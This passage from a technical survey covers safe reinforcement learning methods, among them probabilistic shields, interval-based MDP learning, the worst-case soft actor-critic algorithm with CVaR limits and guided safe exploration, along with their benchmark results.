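$$\{a : P_{\max}(\text{safe for } h \text{ steps} \mid s,a) \ge 1-\theta\}$$

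and blocks the rest. If no action passes, it allows those that are almost as safe as the safest one. The agent can then use nearly any learning algorithm to choose among the allowed actions.

This guarantee differs from a limit on expected cost. Suppose the cost of 1 in the small example stands for an accident. A shield that tolerates a 5% risk would always block the costly action, which is certain to cause an accident, whereas the best CMDP policy takes it on one in nine visits to A. However, a limit on expected cost counts every risk the agent takes, while this kind of shield does not account for earlier ones. If the lookahead covers only one danger at a time, an agent can take twenty separate 4% risks without being blocked, which gives it a 56% chance of at least one accident.

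Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall address this in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Like Simão, they assume the safety dynamics are known, but their shield limits the total probability of reaching an unsafe state, both during and after training.

Building a shield is now fairly simple when a simulator already contains the model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that exports the model of a gridworld with a single command and computes the shield once, before training. For a system such as a steel plant, someone has to write the model or learn it from data.

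### Learning probabilities as intervals

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which Simão wrote with Marnix Suilen, David Parker and Nils Jansen, assumes that the agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Each unknown probability starts as an interval from almost 0 to almost 1. Each interval also has a strength, which is the number of past examples it counts for. The strength is itself a range, initially 5 to 10.

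Suppose new data contain $N$ tries of an action, $k$ of which led to a particular state. Each end $q$ of that state's interval moves to

$$q' = \frac{n\,q + k}{n + N}$$

where $n$ is the upper strength if the new frequencies agree with the current intervals and the lower strength if they conflict. A conflict therefore gives the old interval less weight. Afterwards, both strengths grow by $N$.

If a car skids on 3 of its first 10 stops, the interval for its probability of skidding shrinks to between 15% and 65%. After another 100 stops with 30 skids, it runs from 27.5% to 35.8%. Then the road ices over, and the car skids on 80 of the next 100 stops. The interval jumps to roughly 52–56%, entirely above its old range but still far below 80%, because the old stops count for so much. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap the strength when the environment may change. With a cap of 10 to 20, the same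 data move the interval to about 75–76%.

Suilen and colleagues add that a conflict can make an interval wider again. Under their formula, this can happen only if an action has at least three possible outcomes. With two, as here, the interval moves but always gets narrower.

As the icy road shows, these intervals can miss the true probability, and they carry no guarantee for a finite amount of data. The paper also tests intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, which do offer one as long as the environment stays the same. (The preprint's formula divides the width of each interval by the number of transitions. That cannot be right, since narrower intervals make a miss more likely. The standard argument divides the permitted error rate instead.)

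"Anytime" means that the user can stop the learning at any moment and get a policy computed for the worst probabilities within the current intervals, along with a prediction of its worst-case performance. If that performance is not good enough, learning continues. The agent collects data with a separate, optimistic policy, so the method lacks the protection that AlwaysSafe provides during learning.

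In benchmarks that included aircraft collision avoidance and a betting game, the updating intervals led to an optimal policy sooner than the other methods. Planning with single estimated probabilities often overestimated how well the policy would perform, whereas the predictions from intervals were cautious with few exceptions.

The test with a changing environment used a chain of 30 states. One action moved the agent forward with probability 95% and otherwise sent it back to the start, and another had these probabilities reversed. Between the 100th and the 100,000th run, Suilen and colleagues swapped the two actions' probabilities, so the best action became the worst. Only the updating intervals led to the best policy both before and after the swap. A lower cap on the strength made them adapt faster.

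In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use these intervals to build a shield without knowing the probabilities in advance. They recompute it every 1,000 episodes as the data accumulate. A pessimistic shield blocks unfamiliar actions along with dangerous ones, so the agent would never find out which unfamiliar actions are harmless. They therefore make 5% of the agent's actions random and exempt those from the shield, so violations still occur during training.

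The final policies were much safer in some tasks. In one, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk of an accident at each of 100 steps. The final policy had an accident in 40.1% of episodes without a shield and in none with the adaptive shield. But this required a lookahead of at least 100 steps. With 75 or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and had as many accidents as without a shield.

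Simão's 2025 work on robust POMDPs applies worst-case planning to agents that cannot see the full state. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024), a preprint from this line of research, alternates between choosing unfavourable probabilities from the uncertainty set and computing a policy with memory for the resulting POMDP. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, helps find that policy.

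## Limiting the worst outcomes with neural networks: WCSAC and guided exploration

Counting examples works only if the same states recur. A robot that measures the distances around it with lidar, a laser sensor, may never get the same readings twice. Even if it took only 16 readings and a designer rounded each to one of ten levels, there would be $10^{16}$ states. Nearly all of SPIBB's counts would be zero, and AlwaysSafe's linear program would be far too large to solve.

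A neural network can estimate quantities such as the expected future cost of turning left directly from the readings, without a list of states. Similar readings tend to produce similar estimates, so what the robot learns near one obstacle helps it near the next. But a network's estimate has no bound on its error comparable to the confidence interval that comes with a count. Without such bounds, these methods cannot build an uncertainty set, so the evidence for their safety comes mainly from tests.

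### When the average hides the worst episodes

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which Qisong Yang published with Simão, Simon Tindemans and Matthijs Spaan in 2021, addresses a weakness of the usual CMDP limit on expected cost. A policy can keep its average cost within the limit while many individual episodes exceed it. Yang (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a two-step task. At each step the agent can either move, which brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay put, which brings neither. With a cost limit of 1.8, the best policy moves with 90% probability at each step, for an expected cost of 1.8. However, it moves twice in 81% of episodes, and each of those episodes has a cost of 2, which is over the limit.

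WCSAC instead limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes the agent more cautious.

WCSAC extends the soft actor-critic algorithm. In that algorithm, one neural network, called the actor, chooses actions, and other networks, called critics, estimate how much future reward those actions lead to. The actor learns to favour actions with high estimates and gets a bonus for varying its choices so that it keeps exploring.

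To this, WCSAC adds a safety critic made of two networks, which predict the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of the future cost. If that cost follows a normal distribution, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mu + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the point below which a fraction $\alpha$ of it lies. Take a policy with a mean cost of 15, a standard deviation of 10 and a limit of 25. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the fraction in the formula is about 1.755, so the CVaR is about 32.6 and the policy is too risky. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the fraction is about 0.195 and the CVaR about 17.0, so the same policy is acceptable.

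The actor then maximises the estimated reward minus $\omega$ times the CVaR, plus the bonus for variety. The safety weight $\omega$ rises while the CVaR exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. The weighted CVaR term is the kind of penalty Simão distrusts, except that the algorithm keeps adjusting the weight.

WCSAC's critic predicts discounted cost, but the designer sets a limit on the undiscounted total. WCSAC approximates the equivalent discounted limit by assuming that cost builds up evenly over the episode. With 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 15 becomes 1.5. Yang acknowledges that the assumption is not strictly correct, since an episode often starts with a stretch with no cost.

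### The first tests

Yang tested WCSAC in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the simplest one, a robot has to reach a goal on a flat map and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends in a hazardous area. The baselines were plain soft actor-critic, which ignores cost; SAC-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty on the average cost; and CPO, which changes the policy in small steps meant to respect the limit. The table gives results from 300 test episodes after training, with a cost limit of 15:

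| Method | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst 10% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | -0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on average, but nearly all of its cost came from the worst tenth of episodes, in which the robot spent about 142 steps in the hazard. Only WCSAC with $\alpha = 0.1$ kept the worst tenth within the limit. It did so by staying far from the hazard, and it had the lowest return in the table.

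The comparison used only three training runs per method. WCSAC with $\alpha = 0.9$ comes close to limiting the average cost, so it should behave much like SAC-Lagrangian, yet its mean cost was less than a third as high. A single bad run of SAC-Lagrangian could explain much of that gap.

### From a normal curve to quantiles

Costs often do not follow a normal distribution. Suppose nine episodes in ten have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 100. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, so the formula gives a CVaR of about 63 for the worst 10%, but the true value is 100. With a limit of 70, WCSAC would accept this policy.

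In an article published online by the journal *Machine Learning* in 2022, Yang, Simão, Tindemans and Spaan therefore replaced the two networks with a new safety critic, an implicit quantile network. It takes a fraction $\tau$ as an extra input and returns the cost that the episode will stay below with probability $\tau$. During training with $\tau = 0.9$, an estimate that is too low is penalized nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the estimate up until only about a tenth of outcomes exceed it. To get the CVaR for the worst 10%, WCSAC draws random values of $\tau$ between 0.9 and 1 and averages the network's outputs. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but each training update takes about twice as long.

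Yang compared the two versions on a toy problem in which a simulated spy chooses how much risk to take on each mission. The agency retires spies early if their first five missions yield too little, so the costs form two clusters, one for short careers and one for long ones. The normal version exceeded the limit for small values of $\alpha$, while the quantile version stayed within it at every $\alpha$ that Yang tried.

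Yang then moved to harder Safety Gym tasks, with ten training runs per method. In PointGoal, the robot has to avoid several hazards and a vase. In CarButton, a car-like robot has to press the right button while avoiding moving obstacles. PPO-Lagrangian, an additional baseline, combines a widely used learning algorithm with a penalty on average cost. The limit was 25, and the cost columns give the average over the worst half of episodes:

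| Method | PointGoal return | PointGoal cost | CarButton return | CarButton cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 28.85 | 71.59 | 21.36 | 247.13 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 17.81 | 30.11 | 0.45 | 35.09 |
| WCSAC, normal, α = 0.5 | 19.50 | 38.29 | 7.06 | 62.97 |
| WCSAC, quantiles, α = 0.5 | 9.23 | 22.60 | 0.64 | 20.13 |

Only the quantile version respected the limit, but doing so greatly reduced its return. In CarButton its return was 3% of that of unconstrained soft actor-critic, so the robot was safe largely because it achieved very little. The quantile version was also not always the best choice when only the average cost mattered. In PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 24.5 and a return of 17.8, while quantile WCSAC with $\alpha = 1$ had a mean cost of 23.4 and a return of 15.5.

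The normal version apparently failed because it underestimated its policy's costs. Its safety weight soon became small, as it should when the CVaR is within the limit, but the real costs were still far above the limit. The small weight then put little pressure on the actor to become safer.

Neither version has a proof of safety during training, because the agent has no prior knowledge of the hazards. Yang acknowledges this and notes that there is no proof of convergence either. WCSAC can produce a cautious final policy, but it is better suited to training in a simulator than on a real robot.

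### Too cautious to find the safe route

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small maze to show that caution can also stop the agent from finding a good policy. A short route to the goal passes a spot where a guard sometimes stands. This route costs 2 without the guard and 20 with the guard, while a longer route always costs 4. The agent's average cost over the worst 5% of episodes must not exceed 5.

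If the guard is there 15% of the time, the short route has an average cost of 4.7, so SAC-Lagrangian took it in every run. But in the worst 5% of episodes its cost is 20, so a cautious agent should take the long route. WCSAC learned to do so in six of ten training runs, and in only three of ten when the guard was there 10% of the time. When it failed, it got stuck and took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that it overestimated the cost of the long route and so never explored it enough to correct the estimate.

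Their own algorithm, ORAC, adds optimism to WCSAC. It trains several critics and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. While exploring, it favours actions whose reward might be high and whose worst-case cost might be low. ORAC found the long route in 100% of runs with the more frequent guard and in 80% with the rarer one.

McCarthy and colleagues note that WCSAC can fail to find a policy within the limit on harder tasks. They tested the quantile version on two tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a limit of 10 on the average cost of the worst half of episodes. That average was 14.3 in PointGoal1 and 25.8 in PointButton1. In Yang's results, by contrast, the quantile version met its limit in similar tasks. The two studies used different episode lengths and implementations, so their findings do not directly contradict each other, but they suggest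 that success depends on the setup.

For the main comparison, McCarthy and colleagues therefore gave WCSAC a way of calculating the CVaR that is easier to optimise. ORAC's lead over this stronger version was small. In PointButton1, ORAC's cost over the worst half was 9.6, against 11.9 for WCSAC, with almost the same reward. When the limit applied to the worst quarter instead, both exceeded it, ORAC by slightly more (12.7 against 11.4). In a simulation of heating and cooling a building during power cuts, both stayed within the limit and ORAC earned more reward. ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration either.

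### A guide that knows the dangers but not the task

An agent that cannot learn safely from scratch can first learn about the dangers elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) splits the work between two policies, a guide and a student. The guide learns in a controlled setting, such as a laboratory or simulator, where accidents are acceptable. It receives the costs but not the reward of the eventual task, which may not exist yet. It is instead rewarded for the distance it covers at each step, so it learns to move around widely within the cost limit. The student then learns the real task in the real setting, with the guide's help. One guide can help many students with different tasks.

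The student gets help in two ways. It earns a bonus for choosing actions that the guide would be likely to choose:

$$r'' = r + \omega \log \pi_{\text{guide}}(a \mid s)$$

Here $r$ is the task's own reward and $\omega$ is again a safety weight. The weight is large while the student is unsafe, which strongly rewards imitation, and it shrinks as the student becomes safe, so that the task reward dominates.

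The guide can also take control. The rule that worked best, control-switch, has the student start each episode and the guide take over from the first cost until the episode ends. A student that causes fewer costs therefore keeps control for longer. The alternative, linear decay, has the guide act most of the time at first and lowers its share at a fixed rate, regardless of how safe the student has become.

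Control-switch reacts only after something has gone wrong. This is fine if the limit allows several small mistakes per episode, but it would be no use against a crash that must never happen. A shield instead blocks the dangerous action beforehand.

### What has to match

Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the controlled setting is also safe in the real one, under three assumptions. The available actions must be the same. The real cost limit must be at least as high as the one used in training. And whatever the guide cannot see, such as the location of the goal, must make no difference to future cost. If $\Xi(s)$ is the part of state $s$ that the guide sees, then

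$$\Xi(s_1) = \Xi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Q^C_\pi(s_1,a) = Q^C_\pi(s_2,a)$$

for every action $a$, where $Q^C_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected future cost of taking $a$ in $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. This resembles the condition for AlwaysSafe's abstract model, but here nobody has to write the model down.

(The paper states the third assumption for every policy $\pi$ in the real task. That is too strong for its own experiments with moving goals, since a policy that heads straight for the goal incurs more cost when a hazard is in the way. The proof needs the assumption only for policies that ignore what the guide cannot see.)

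The theorem applies only to the guide acting alone, not to the student or to the mixture of the two that acts during training. It also assumes that the guide is safe, but the guide is a neural network trained with SAC-Lagrangian, which does not guarantee safety.

### How well the guide worked

The tests used three Safety Gym tasks with cost limits of 5, 8 and 25, and ten training runs each. With control-switch, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training in all three tasks. Of the other methods, only EGPO did the same, and it had an expert policy already trained on the real task. When trained from scratch, SAC-Lagrangian and CPO exceeded the limit early in the two easier tasks and never became safe in the hardest. Pretraining them on the guide's task did not make them safe and sometimes made matters worse. Linear decay exceeded the limit in the two harder tasks.

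Control-switch also learned fast and soon earned about as much reward as EGPO. Its student could eventually act alone, whereas EGPO's student was still unsafe without its expert. These comparisons leave out the time spent training the guide, on the grounds that many students can share one guide.

Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time in the simplest task. When the student always chose its own actions, it ended up safe but broke the limit early in training. When the guide always acted, training was safe but the student did not learn a good, safe policy. A fixed imitation bonus, or one that shrank on a schedule, slowed learning. A guide trained without the reward for covering distance was safe but explored little, and learning was also slower with it.

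### When the laboratory differs from the real world

The proof for the guide does not hold if the same action has different effects in the two settings, for instance because a real floor is more slippery than the simulated one. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) addresses this case. In an earlier version of the work, *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (2024), Zubia and colleagues trained the guide while a disturbance interfered with its actions, so that it learned to stay safe even when its actions did not have their usual effect. In the 2025 experiments, their policies coped with changed dynamics and remained safe after the transfer. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem with an algorithm that varies the simulator at random, plans pessimistically and has a proof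 of safe transfer.

Choosing the order in which the agent meets its tasks can also reduce accidents. A curriculum, a sequence of tasks of increasing difficulty, usually speeds up learning, but an ordinary one may include tasks that the agent cannot yet do safely. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that takes safety into account when generating the sequence. In the paper's tests, the method reached optimal performance with fewer violations during training than the other curriculum methods compared.
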